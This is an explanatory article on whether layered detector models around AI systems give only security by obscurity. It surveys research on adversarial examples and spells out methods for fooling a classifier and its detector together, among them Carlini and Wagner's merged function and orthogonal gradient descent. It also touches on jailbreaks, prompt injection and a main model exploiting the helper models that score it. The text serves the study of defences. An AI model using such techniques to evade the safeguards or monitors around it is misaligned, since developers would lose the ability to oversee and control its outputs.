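# Security by obscurity in layered AI defences: does adding detector models make a system safer?

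## What is the argument that stacked detectors give only security by obscurity?

Security by obscurity is protection that lasts only while attackers do not know how a system works. Engineers use the phrase as a criticism, and some researchers now apply it to the common practice of surrounding an AI model with other models that try to detect and block attacks. These detectors are also machine-learning systems, with a long record of failing against people who try to fool them. Critics say that an attacker who learns how a detector works can fool it and the model behind it at once, so the developer's good test results depended on attackers not having that knowledge. Supporters answer that several imperfect detectors with different weaknesses can stop most of the attacks that each would miss alone, and that attacks requiring a lot of time and resources are much better than quick, easy ones.

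### A guarded chatbot

Suppose a developer wants its chatbot never to help anyone make a chemical weapon. A user's request goes first to an input detector, a model that estimates how likely the request is to be harmful. If the estimate is low enough, the request reaches the chatbot, which has itself been trained to refuse harmful requests. An output detector then checks the chatbot's answer before the user sees it, and withholds it if it looks dangerous.

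The chatbot is the *main model*, the one the defence protects. In older research this is usually an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. A *detector* is any additional model that flags or blocks suspicious inputs or outputs; developers also call it a guard, a filter, a safeguard or a classifier. Together they form a *layered defence*, or defence in depth, because an attack must get past all of the safeguards to succeed. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, describes these same three parts as the typical design. Anthropic guarded its Claude 4 Opus model this way, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced similar plans.

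The developer of a detector picks a threshold above which it blocks an input. A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs that a detector wrongly flags. At a rate of 1%, a chatbot that receives a million harmless requests a day blocks ten thousand of them. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts, or of target requests, on which the attacker gets what they wanted. Neither rate means much alone, since a detector that blocked everything would have an attack success rate of zero but would also flag every harmless input.

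The attacker's input depends on the system. Against an image classifier, it is an *adversarial example*, an input altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. Against a chatbot, it may be a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a language model to give help it is meant to refuse. In a *prompt injection*, the attacker makes the model act for them by hiding instructions in material it reads, such as a web page that a user has asked it to summarise.

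### Secret designs and secret keys

The distrust of secret designs is older than computers. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, published an article on military ciphers that gave six rules for a good one. Armies had many more messages to protect because of the telegraph, and units in the field could not carry large secret codebooks without losing some to the enemy. Kerckhoffs's second rule was that the system should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. The third was that correspondents must be able to change the key at will. Cryptographers now take Kerckhoffs's principle to be that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon put it more briefly: "the enemy knows the system". A designer should assume this is true, even though many enemies do not know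 the system.

A cipher's design is the procedure that scrambles the message, and its key is a short string of digits that the procedure takes in along with the message. An army may keep both secret, but engineers rely on the secrecy of the key and distrust the secrecy of the design, mainly because a key is easier to replace. If a spy copies today's key, the army can issue another tomorrow, but if he copies the design of a machine that every regiment carries, the army has to invent, build and hand out a new one, and its messages are exposed in the meantime. Designs are also harder to keep secret, because designers, manufacturers, operators and repairers all know them. Finally, engineers can calculate how hard a key is to guess, but nobody can calculate the chance that a design will still be secret next year. A key of 128 binary digits has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38, and an attacker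 who can do no better than guess must try half of them on average.

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) argues that secrecy can also make a design worse, because outsiders cannot find and report flaws in something they have never seen. It adds that relying on obscurity can create a false sense of security. The paper distinguishes obscurity as the main protection from obscurity as one measure among many, and Kerckhoffs's warning applies to the first. A developer who does not publish a detector's details is not necessarily relying mainly on obscurity. To establish that, critics have to show that the detector would fail if the details came out.

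Researchers applied the principle to machine learning well before chatbots were common. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, advises testers to assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, even where attackers can only send inputs and read answers. It allows a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Some designers have tried to build detectors that meet these conditions. The image detector in *The Taboo Trap* (2018), for example, can be given something like a cryptographic key. *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) disputes the principle, and remarks that practitioners have never stopped relying on obscurity, though without any discernible method.

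### What the attacker knows

"The attacker knows the defence" can mean several things. Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge, taken from earlier work by Battista Biggio and colleagues. They apply to the guarded chatbot as follows.

- **Unaware of the detector.** The attacker prepares an attack on the main model alone and does not know that anything else is there. Carlini and Wagner call this the zero-knowledge adversary.
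- **Aware of its type.** The attacker knows what sort of detector is in place and how the developer trained it, but does not have the trained detector itself or the exact training data. This is the limited-knowledge adversary.
- **In full possession of it.** The attacker has the detector and its parameters, the numbers that training sets and that fix how it behaves, and can try to evade detector and main model together. This is the perfect-knowledge adversary.

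An attacker of the middle kind can still do a lot. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, this attacker trained a substitute detector in the same way as the real one but on different data, attacked the substitute, and checked whether the attack also worked on the real detector. The method depends on *transfer*, the tendency of an attack made against one model to work on another.

The terms *white-box* and *black-box* overlap with these levels but don't match them exactly. A white-box attacker can see a model's design and parameters, while a black-box attacker sees only its answers. The third level is white-box access to everything. But a black-box attacker may still know about the detector, because a blocked request may be enough to reveal it.

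Ways of testing a defence can also be sorted by these levels. A *static test* uses a fixed set of attacks made without regard to the defence, so it tests the detector against attackers of the first kind. An *adaptive attack* is designed for the particular defence in place, so its maker needs to know something about that defence.

With the levels in hand, the charge of obscurity becomes a matter of subtraction. Let A be the attack success rate when there is no detector, U the rate when there is a detector and the attackers are unaware of it, and K the rate when equally skilled attackers know it fully. The protection that a static test reports is A − U, and it splits in two:

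A − U = (A − K) + (K − U)

The first bracket is the protection that remains once attackers know about the detector, and the second is the protection that is lost. Suppose attackers succeed on 80% of target requests without a detector, 5% when they are unaware of it and 70% when they know about it. The static test then shows a fall of 75 percentage points, of which 10 are robust protection and 65 are obscurity. If informed attackers succeeded on only 15% of requests, the test would show the same 75-point fall, even though 65 points would be robust protection and 10 would be obscurity.

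### The argument in five premises

The critics' case has five steps.

1. Detectors share the weaknesses of other neural networks, the family of machine-learning systems to which most detectors and main models belong.
2. An attacker who knows a detector can find inputs that fool it and the main model together.
3. The designs of detectors become known, or known well enough.
4. Protection measured against unaware attackers therefore overstates how safe the system is.
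5. Each detector is also one more thing to attack.

The first premise is empirical and has the widest support of the five. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of attacks on defences for language models, states it in almost the same words. It would be surprising if the premise were false, because developers build detectors with the same materials and methods as the models those detectors guard.

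The second premise is also empirical and does not follow from the first, although writers sometimes treat it as if it did. Carlini and Wagner remark that since adversarial examples can fool a single classifier, "it makes sense" that they can fool a classifier and a detector. This is a guess, because many inputs might fool the main model and many harmful inputs might get past the detector without any input doing both. Carlini and Wagner tested the guess and found inputs that did both for all ten image detectors they examined. Their result concerns small changes to images. An attack on the guarded chatbot must also make the main model produce an answer that gets past the output detector and is still useful to the attacker.

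The third premise concerns people and companies as well as models. Employees leave, developers publish papers, and a company may build its detector on a model that anyone can download. FAR.AI advises developers to keep the models they use as production filters strictly separate from publicly available ones, which makes sense only if resemblance to a public model helps attackers. Because attacks can transfer between models, the premise doesn't have to claim that attackers will obtain the original detector, since a good enough substitute will do. How often and how quickly all this happens is an empirical question.

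The fourth step follows from the first three, and part of it needs no evidence. An informed attacker can always ignore the information and do what an unaware attacker would have done, so K can never be lower than U. A test against unaware attackers can therefore overstate a detector's benefit but never understate it. The size of the overstatement does need evidence, and the detector's practical value depends on it. The word "only" in "only security by obscurity" means that A − K is close to zero. Someone could accept the first four steps and still think that A − K is large enough to justify adding the detector.

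Unlike the others, the fifth premise would matter even if no detector had any secrets. A system's *attack surface* is the set of points where an attacker can try to affect it, and a detector that reads whatever strangers send is one of those points. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) lists "new attack surfaces" among the drawbacks of detectors, along with complexity and slower responses, but also credits detectors with improving robustness. Evidence is needed on whether the extra point lets attackers do anything they could not do before. A detector that can only block will not produce a dangerous answer on its own.

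### Who has made the argument, and about what

The premises come from different writers with different systems in mind, and support for one setting does not always carry over to another.

FAR.AI's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) states the argument most directly: "We can't rely on security by obscurity". Its evidence for the first premise is that FAR.AI knew of no machine-learning system that solved a non-trivial problem and had withstood a well-resourced attack. Its own best example was KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. FAR.AI trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and that opponent beat a superhuman version of KataGo in 97% of games. Without further training, the same opponent won around 3% of games against two other strong Go programs, so the attack transferred only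 slightly.

The essay, however, is about helper models that developers use to train or check a more powerful main model, not filters around a chatbot, and the attacker it considers is the main model itself. When a helper scores answers during training, the main model is rewarded for any answer that earns a high score, deserved or not, so training constantly pushes it to exploit the helper's mistakes. The essay rates the risk of exploitation as high for that arrangement and as low to medium for tools that only audit a finished model. It says a one-off final check would be hard for the main model to fool, partly because the model might know little about how the check works, and suggests that limiting what the main model knows about its helpers could help. The essay therefore warns against relying on obscurity but also recommends some of it, which is consistent if obscurity is one measure among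 many. Applying its sentence about obscurity to deployed filters would require further argument.

In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) review a decade of research on adversarial examples. By their count, adaptive attacks bypassed more than 50 defences published at leading machine-learning venues, often using methods that already existed when the defence was published. They blame faulty testing and reliance on "security through obscurity", and cite Kerckhoffs to support white-box testing.

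"Obscurity" has a slightly different meaning in their account. Many of the broken defences were public, but they hid the path that an automatic attack follows towards a successful input, for instance by adding random steps that left the attacker's software without a useful signal. Testers found that they could detect this by letting the attacker change a picture without any limit, even replacing it with a different picture. Every classifier must fail under those conditions, so a defence that still seems to hold has only disrupted the tester's tools. The check does not work well for language models, since at the time of writing even attackers with no limits on their text needed a lot of manual work to succeed.

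Schwinn and colleagues do not count this history against detectors for language models. They point out that a chatbot's answer has a meaning that a second model can check, whereas detectors for images had only the picture to examine, because the classifier's output was a bare label. They credit input and output classifiers for language models with strong results, but complain that outsiders often cannot tell what produces those results. In 2023 researchers developed attacks on openly available models that also worked on large commercial chatbots, and soon afterwards some of the chatbots resisted them. According to Schwinn and colleagues, nobody outside the companies can say whether the models had become more robust or the companies had added a defence that works until attackers learn of it.

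For prompt injection, the best-known sceptic is the software developer Simon Willison. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) hoped that model providers would find a clean way to separate instructions from user input, and asked for research proving that it could work. His post the next day was titled "You can't solve AI security problems with more AI". He later joked that the hardest problem in computer science was convincing AI enthusiasts that "they can't solve prompt injection vulnerabilities using more AI".

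In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a survey of open problems, Anwar and colleagues (2024) report the concern that a sufficiently resourceful attacker should in principle be able to get around "security by complexity", and fails only for practical reasons. They do not develop this into a full argument, and they also give evidence against it. In late 2023, automated attacks had trouble with two simple defences, one that rewords each request and one that flags improbable strings of text. They also call checking a model's output a very strong baseline defence where harmful outputs can be identified. They treat the limits of the whole approach as an open challenge and ask for adaptive attacks to find them.

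### Holes that do not line up

The case for layers usually begins with the Swiss cheese model from James Reason, a psychologist who studied how accidents happen. The model treats each safeguard as a slice of cheese with holes, since no safeguard is expected to catch everything. An accident gets through only where the holes in every slice line up, so slices with holes in different places can together stop accidents that one slice alone would miss.

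Suppose each of the chatbot's three safeguards misses one attack in ten. If the misses are independent, one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But if all three miss the same attacks, one in ten still gets through, as it would with only one safeguard.

On this view, the second premise is false, or at least too broad. The view also reverses an old complaint about security, which *Gaming security by obscurity* calls the Fortification Principle: the defender has to defend every route, while the attacker needs only one. When safeguards are placed one behind another on the same route, the attacker has to beat all of them, and the defender needs only one to work. The guarded chatbot's safeguards also check different things. The input detector checks the request, which an attacker can disguise. The output detector checks the answer, which has to contain the help in some form if it is to help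 someone make a chemical weapon.

Defenders of layers can also accept Willison's point but deny that it matters much, because attackers who fail for practical reasons still fail. Kerckhoffs's first rule was that a cipher must be practically, if not mathematically, indecipherable, and most locks people rely on meet no higher standard. An attack that takes a skilled team several months is beyond nearly everyone who might want to try it, and a developer who watches for repeated blocked requests may close the team's account long before it finishes.

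The picture's weakness is that it comes from accidents, which happen without anyone searching for holes. An attacker who knows the detector can discard inputs that fool the main model but get caught, and keep searching for one that gets past both. Whether that search succeeds depends on whether such an input exists and how much work it takes to find, so independence measured on ordinary attacks does not settle the outcome.

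## How can one altered image fool both a classifier and its detector?

An attacker with access to an image classifier's internals can make an adversarial example using the same method the developer used to train the classifier. If the system also has a detector, the attacker can often combine the two models into one and use that method to fool both.

### Changing the pixels instead of the parameters

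Training starts with a *loss*, a number that is high when the classifier's answers are wrong and low when they are right. For every parameter, a program calculates how much a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. The list of these slopes is the *gradient*. The program moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then recalculates the slopes and repeats. This process is called *gradient descent*, and after enough steps the classifier gets most pictures right.

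An attacker uses the training procedure to adjust the image's pixels instead of the model's parameters. For each pixel, the program calculates whether brightening it slightly would bring the classifier closer to a mistake, then adjusts it accordingly. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many published defences, sums this up in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*: "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." In Carlini's example, a classifier recognises a picture of a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After a change that people can hardly see, it is 99% confident that the picture shows guacamole.

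Small changes to an image may be enough to fool a model because their effects add up, an explanation Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and an artificial neuron multiplies each by a weight and sums the results. If the attacker shifts every number by 0.01, always in the direction that raises the sum, the total moves by about 31 times the average size of a weight. Random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about half the size of one weight. Other researchers dispute that this fully explains the effect, but it shows why having thousands of numbers to change helps the attacker.

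Carlini and Wagner write the attacker's goal as a single quantity to minimise:

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

Here x is the original picture and x′ the altered one. The first term is the squared distance between them: square the change in each pixel and add up the results. The second term is a loss, ℓ, times a constant, c. The classifier gives each class i a score Z_i, and its answer is the class with the highest score. If the attacker wants the answer to be class t, the loss is

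ℓ(x′) = max( highest score of any other class − Z_t , −κ )

If κ is zero and the classifier scores "cat" at 7 and "guacamole" at 3, the loss is 4. As the search changes the pixels, the gap narrows. Once guacamole overtakes cat, the loss is zero and can't fall further, so the only way to reduce the total is to bring the picture closer to the original. The search therefore tends to end at a picture that the classifier only just labels as guacamole. A larger κ makes the classifier more confident in its mistake but requires a bigger change to the picture.

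The constant c balances the two terms, and the program finds it by trial and error. If c is too small, the picture hardly changes and keeps its correct label, while a value that is too large fools the classifier but lets people see the tampering. Carlini and Wagner report their results as *distortion*, the distance between the original and altered pictures, which is the square root of the first term.

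### Two models in one function

Now add a detector that gives each picture a score Z_D, positive if the picture looks like an attack and negative if it looks natural. The attacker needs a picture that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts. Carlini and Wagner's solution is to merge the two models into a single classifier with one more class. If the original classifier F has N classes with scores Z_F,1 to Z_F,N, the merged function G has N + 1:

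G_i = Z_F,i for i = 1, …, N

G_(N+1) = (Z_D + 1) × the largest Z_F

The extra class means "adversarial". When Z_D is positive, the multiplier is above 1, so the extra class beats every ordinary class. When Z_D is negative, the multiplier is below 1, the extra class loses, and the winner is whichever class F would have chosen. (This assumes that the largest class score is positive.)

Suppose an attacker wants a two-class classifier to label a picture as class 2. Partway through the search, the class scores are (4, 1) and the detector's score is 0.5. The extra class scores 1.5 × 4 = 6, which exceeds 4, so the system flags the picture. Some steps later, the class scores are (2, 3), but the detector's score is still 0.5. The classifier is now wrong, but the extra class scores 1.5 × 3 = 4.5, so the system still flags the picture. The attacker's loss is 4.5 − 3 = 1.5, so the search continues. Eventually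 the detector's score drops to −0.4. The extra class now scores 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, which is below 3, so the picture passes as class 2.

The attacker did not need a new method, because G behaves like an ordinary classifier and the program that attacked F can attack G. Carlini and Wagner chose the exact formula for G because it keeps G on roughly the same scale as the classifier's scores. If the loss varies by several orders of magnitude during the search, no value of c will balance the two terms, and the program can fail to find a working picture even when one exists.

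The algebra does not guarantee that there is a picture to find, so the search can still come back empty.

### The hope of early 2017

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small detector network to the middle layers of an image classifier. They trained the detector on 45,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, together with a copy of each picture altered in ways people could not see. They tested it on an even mix of clean and altered pictures, where guessing would be right half the time. The detector was right more than 80% of the time against every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% of the time against attacks that pushed it below 10%.

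These attacks ignored the detector. Metzen and colleagues also built one that didn't. It tried to increase a weighted sum of the classifier's loss and the detector's loss:

(1 − σ) × classifier's loss + σ × detector's loss

The weight σ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the attack's effort goes into fooling the detector. With σ at 0.3 or 0.4, a single small change to each image kept the classifier's accuracy below 30% and left the detector doing little better than guessing.

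Metzen and colleagues then trained a new detector against this attack. Throughout training, they generated new joint attacks on the current version of the detector, with σ picked at random, so the attacks changed as the detector improved. The retrained detector was right more than 70% of the time for every value of σ. Metzen and colleagues called it "considerably harder to fool" and suggested that retraining might leave fewer images that fool both models, or might make those images harder for gradient descent to find.

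A detector with 70% accuracy can still miss most altered pictures. If clean and altered pictures are equally common, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones and misses 55% of the altered ones is right 70% of the time. The two suggested reasons also have different implications for a defender. The protection is real if fewer pictures exist that fool both models, but if they are only harder to find, it may disappear when somebody improves the search.

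### Ten detectors

The ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner beat later that year came from the first seven papers to propose detectors. Three were additional neural networks, including the one from Metzen and colleagues. Three used principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the main directions in which a set of images varies. Two used other statistical tests, and two relied on randomness or blurring. Carlini and Wagner tested them on images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits.

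Against an informed attacker, five of the ten detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures. Six were also much weaker than their designers believed against attackers who did not know about them, because many of the designers had tested against weak attacks. Carlini and Wagner did not need the merged function for the blurring method. A blur is arithmetic on neighbouring pixels, so a blur followed by a classifier is a slightly longer network, and fooling it took no more distortion than fooling the classifier alone.

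Two of the detectors show how much results can differ between unaware and informed attackers. Kathrin Grosse and colleagues retrained a classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. Zhitao Gong and colleagues left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate network to tell clean images from altered ones. On MNIST, Grosse's method caught 98.5% of unaware attackers' attempts, and the retrained classifier correctly labelled half of the rest. Gong's method caught 98%.

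Carlini and Wagner then attacked both defences with full knowledge of them. Grosse's classifier already had an "adversarial" class, so they ran their usual attack on it directly. They used the merged function G against Gong's detector. Both attacks succeeded 100% of the time. In the notation used earlier, A and K are both 100%, so the robust part of the protection, A − K, is zero, and all the protection measured in the first test came from obscurity.

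However, this kind of attack has no fixed limit on how much it may change a picture, so it continues until it succeeds. A useful detector would therefore increase the distortion needed rather than lower the success rate. The increase was small: adversarial examples had a mean distortion of 2.05 against the unprotected classifier, 2.26 with Grosse's method and 2.31 with Gong's. If the distortion were spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, each pixel would change by about 0.08 instead of 0.07, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

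The detector from Metzen and colleagues did little better. Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy, which caught 99% of simple attacks. Against their stronger attack, which still ignored the detector, the copy caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean pictures. An informed attack on the merged function defeated the detector completely. Mean distortion rose by about a third, from 0.169 to 0.227, but people still could not tell the altered pictures from the originals.

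This result has two limitations. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors because the designers had not released their code, and they found this one especially hard to train, so the original might have done better against unaware attackers. They also trained it in the usual way, on attacks that ignored the detector, which left open whether a detector retrained against joint attacks would be harder to fool.

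### Why handwritten digits flattered the defences

Many of the detectors looked better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, for example, the methods of Grosse and Gong also wrongly flagged 40% of clean images when they caught 70% of attacks made without knowledge of the detectors. An attacker who knew about the detectors needed less than 5% more distortion to beat them.

One cause is that a detector may rely on a quirk of its dataset, as one from Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel did on MNIST. They had noticed that adversarial examples differ from natural pictures in their last principal components, the directions in which natural pictures vary least. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this for MNIST and traced it to the pixels along the border, which are almost always exactly zero because each digit sits in the middle of a black frame. A standard attack makes small changes all over the picture,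 including the border, so the detector was in effect picking up faint grey marks there. An attacker who knows this can leave the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such frame, Carlini and Wagner used the same analysis and found no detectable difference between natural and altered pictures.

A method from Reuben Feinman and colleagues did even worse when applied to photographs instead of digits. It measures how closely a picture's features, as represented in the classifier's last hidden layer, match those of training pictures with the same label. On MNIST, it raised the distortion that an informed attacker needed from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to start noticing. On CIFAR-10, it was useless even against attackers who didn't know about it, because 80% of the altered pictures matched the training pictures better than the originals did. Carlini and Wagner argue that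 the method amounts to comparing a picture with its nearest neighbours, which was already known to work well on digits.

A good result on MNIST is weak evidence that a defence will work on photographs. Carlini and Wagner advise designers never to rely on MNIST alone.

### Searches that fail for the wrong reason

One detector, a second method from Feinman and colleagues, came close to withstanding attack. It runs the classifier many times, each time with a different random selection of its neurons switched off, a technique called *dropout*. If the answers vary too much, it flags the picture.

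Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack used a merged function, as before, and the detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. A tester who stopped there would have reported that the detector was fairly robust. But the attack had failed because the detector's measure of variation was badly scaled, so no value of c could balance the two terms. For their second attack, they fixed a set of copies of the network, each with different neurons switched off, and searched for an image that would push all the copies towards the same wrong answer, leaving no variation to detect. This succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed about five times as much distortion as an attack on the unprotected classifier, though the changes were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors that was not completely broken.

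In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, published the following year, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed that attacks often fail in this way. They examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Eight aimed to make the classifier itself more robust, and the ninth was a detection method. Seven of the nine appeared strong because of *obfuscated gradients*, meaning the slopes an attacker's program computed were missing, random or otherwise useless. With better search methods, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

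Attackers have a different way around each cause of useless slopes. Some defences include a step with no slope, such as rounding a pixel to a few fixed levels. The attacker runs the real defence but calculates the slopes as if that step were a smooth function that closely resembles it. Other defences make a random choice each time they run, for example by resizing the picture by a random amount. The attacker averages the slopes over many random choices. The designers of one such defence had dismissed this averaging as "computationally impossible", and their own strongest attack left the classifier with an accuracy of 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues did the averaging, and the accuracy fell to zero. A third group of defences repeatedly feeds a network's output back into it, which makes the slopes shrink to nothing or grow out of control. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables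 whose slopes do neither.

Only one of the nine was a detection method, and defeating it did not require this treatment. It missed adversarial examples with a high κ, which make a classifier very confident in its mistake, even when the attackers knew nothing about the detector. Its designers told Athalye and colleagues that they had not meant it as a defence.

Some test results suggest that the search for adversarial examples is faulty. An attacker who can see the whole system should never do worse than one who sees only its outputs, and random guessing should not find adversarial examples that gradient descent misses. Carlini's talk describes a defence from a top security conference whose designers reported that accuracy rose under attack, from 92% to 100% on a sample of pictures. When Carlini reversed the direction of the search by changing one character in the code, accuracy dropped to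 5%.

The two defences that Athalye and colleagues could not fault both used *adversarial training*, in which the developer generates attacks during training and teaches the classifier the correct label for each altered picture. The better of the two gave real but limited protection, getting 47% of CIFAR-10 pictures right when an attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

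Schwinn and colleagues describe this kind of obscurity, in which the design is public but nobody has yet worked out how to search for attacks properly. A measured value of K, the success rate of informed attackers, is therefore only the success rate of the best attack tried so far, and the true value can be higher but not lower.

### Satisfying two constraints at once

A detector makes the attacker's search harder, because the attacker must fool two models within one small budget of changes. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, argued that the usual approach of adding the two models' losses together is flawed. The sum can keep falling because the detector's score drops further, long after the detector has accepted the image, while the classifier still gives the right answer. The attack then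 uses up its budget on a model it has already fooled, which Bryniarski and colleagues call *perturbation waste*. Adjusting the weights on the two losses may not help, because the best weight can differ between images and even change during one search.

The first solution is to alter the image in steps, each aimed at only one model. If the classifier doesn't yet give the attacker's target answer, the next step aims at the classifier. If it does, the next step aims at the detector. This way, no step is aimed at a model that the image already fools.

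This can still fail to make progress if the two models require opposite changes, since each step against one undoes the last step against the other. The second solution removes the conflicting part of each step. In a picture with only two pixels, the fastest way to fool the classifier might be to brighten the first pixel by two units for every one unit on the second, while the fastest way to fool the detector might be to darken the first pixel. Brightening the first pixel would then make the detector harder to fool, so the attacker brightens only the second. This still moves the classifier towards a mistake and, if the step is small, leaves the detector's score unchanged. In a real picture with thousands of pixels, much of the step usually remains after this subtraction. The remaining step is at right angles to the other model's gradient, hence "orthogonal" in the title.

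Bryniarski and colleagues tried both versions on four detectors that had been published at leading conferences and that nobody had yet broken. The first detector plants weaknesses in the classifier as bait and looks for attacks that use them. The second reads the classifier's internal activity. The third compares the classifier with a slightly transformed version of it. The fourth looks for disturbed patterns between neighbouring pixels, a method borrowed from the search for hidden messages in images. The table gives the share of attempts in which the classifier gave the picture the attacker's chosen label and the detector accepted the picture. In the first three columns of results, the detector wrongly flags 5% of clean pictures.

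| Detector | Original evaluation | New attack, pixels change by at most 0.01 | New attack, at most 0.031 | Same, but detector flags 50% of clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bait (honeypot) | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Internal activity | at most 13% | 83% | 100% | 87% |
| Transformed twin | at most 9% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| Pixel patterns | 3% | 99% | 100% | 62% |

In the last column, the detectors throw away half of all harmless pictures, which would make them useless in practice, yet most of the attacks still got through. On CIFAR-10, the attacks took only a few minutes on one graphics processor. The designers of the first two detectors checked the altered pictures and confirmed that the attacks worked. The result for the fourth detector is slightly less direct, because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt it with a simpler network as its final stage.

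### White-box detection in 2025 and 2026

Designers now often test their own detectors with a joint attack. For example, *USAD* (2026) gives the attacker full access to both the classifier and the new detector, and subtracts the detection score from the classifier's loss, much as Metzen and colleagues did. One benefit is that recent papers often report results for unaware and informed attackers side by side.

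Detectors can still do much worse against attacks designed to evade them. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, built a detector on a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. The detector compares each picture with a fixed set of general descriptions and looks for an unusual pattern of matches. The researchers measured how often it rated a random altered picture as more suspicious than a random clean one, where guessing would score 50%. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, it scored about 99 to 100% against three kinds of attack that ignored the detector, and 77 to 82% when the same three kinds were designed to evade it.

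In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) found that an adversarial change often grows abruptly at a few points as it passes through the classifier's layers, and they built a detector that looks for these jumps. By the same measure, it scored up to 99.99% against attackers unaware of it. They then attacked the classifier and detector together, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.031 and setting the detector to flag 5% of clean pictures. Under this attack, the system either labelled the picture correctly or flagged it in only 21 to 23% of cases.

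Yun and colleagues also ran the orthogonal attack at the same limit on pixel changes. The four detectors that Bryniarski and colleagues had broken again stopped none of the attacks. A 2024 detector called BEYOND withstood the attack for 14% of pictures, and the new detector for 34%. When pixels could change by only 0.01, these figures rose to 88% for BEYOND and 75% for the new detector. One likely reason for the improvement is that, in almost every picture Yun and colleagues checked, the changes that fooled the classifier conflicted with those needed to avoid triggering the part of the detector that monitors the classifier's layers. The orthogonal attack works around this conflict, but doing so still hampers the attacker when the pixel limit is tight.

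The highest figure Yun and colleagues report comes from pairing the detector BEYOND with a classifier that had undergone adversarial training. With the threshold loosened so that the detector flags 25% of clean pictures, this pair withstood their joint attack for about 93% of pictures. BEYOND with an ordinary classifier withstood it for 19%, so most of the robustness seems to come from the adversarially trained classifier. These figures count only pictures that the classifier got right before the attack, so they leave out any accuracy on clean pictures that was lost through adversarial training. The attack was also a plain weighted sum, a kind that can waste its budget, and it grew slightly stronger as more weight went to the detector, up to the largest weight they tried. Yun and colleagues leave stronger attacks of this sort to future work, so for now 93% is best read as an upper limit.

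Metzen and colleagues claimed in 2017 that training a detector against joint attacks makes it harder to fool. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, November 2026) tested that claim by leaving a classifier unchanged and training a second network, the verifier, on pictures designed to fool both. When the classifier gives a label, the verifier estimates how likely that label is, and the system rejects the picture if the estimate is too low. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked each detector in the comparison by targeting its own score, then counted how many successful alterations it accepted while wrongly flagging about 5% of clean pictures.

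Four older types of detector accepted 97 to 100% of the altered images. The verifier accepted 57% on CIFAR-10, 57% on a set of house numbers and 51% on a set of larger photographs. Its rates were lower because its training included joint attacks. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, it accepted 54% when trained with joint attacks and 99.8% when trained without them. Metzen and colleagues were therefore right that a detector trained this way is harder to fool, but an informed attacker still gets past it more than half the time.

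The protection also depends on the type of change. The verifier was trained on attacks that limit how much any single pixel may change. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far instead limited the total distortion, which lets an attack change a few pixels a lot, the verifier accepted 96% of altered pictures on CIFAR-10 and 95% on the house numbers, but only 38% on the larger photographs. An attacker who knows how the verifier was trained can use the other type of attack.

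Detectors may have better prospects where the attacker has less freedom. An *adversarial patch* is a conspicuous pattern, like a sticker, that fools a model while the rest of the picture stays unchanged. *SpaNN* (2025) describes a patch detector whose designers attacked it with full knowledge of how it works. As they made the patch harder to detect, its ability to fool the main model fell faster than the detector's ability to spot it. Defenders want this result because it means that evading the detector makes the patch less effective against the main model. Two rival patch detectors did much worse against the same attack than their own papers had reported, although the attack was not designed for them. But the evidence for *SpaNN* comes from its own designers, as did the low attack success rates reported for the four detectors that Bryniarski and colleagues later broke.

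## Is it easier to detect an attack than to withstand it?

Detecting an attack seems easier than withstanding it. A classifier that withstands attacks must label every altered picture correctly, while a detector only has to flag the picture as altered so that the system can refuse to answer. Similarly, a bank clerk can often tell that somebody has tampered with a cheque without knowing the original amount. Some designers of image detectors have used this reasoning to justify very simple methods.

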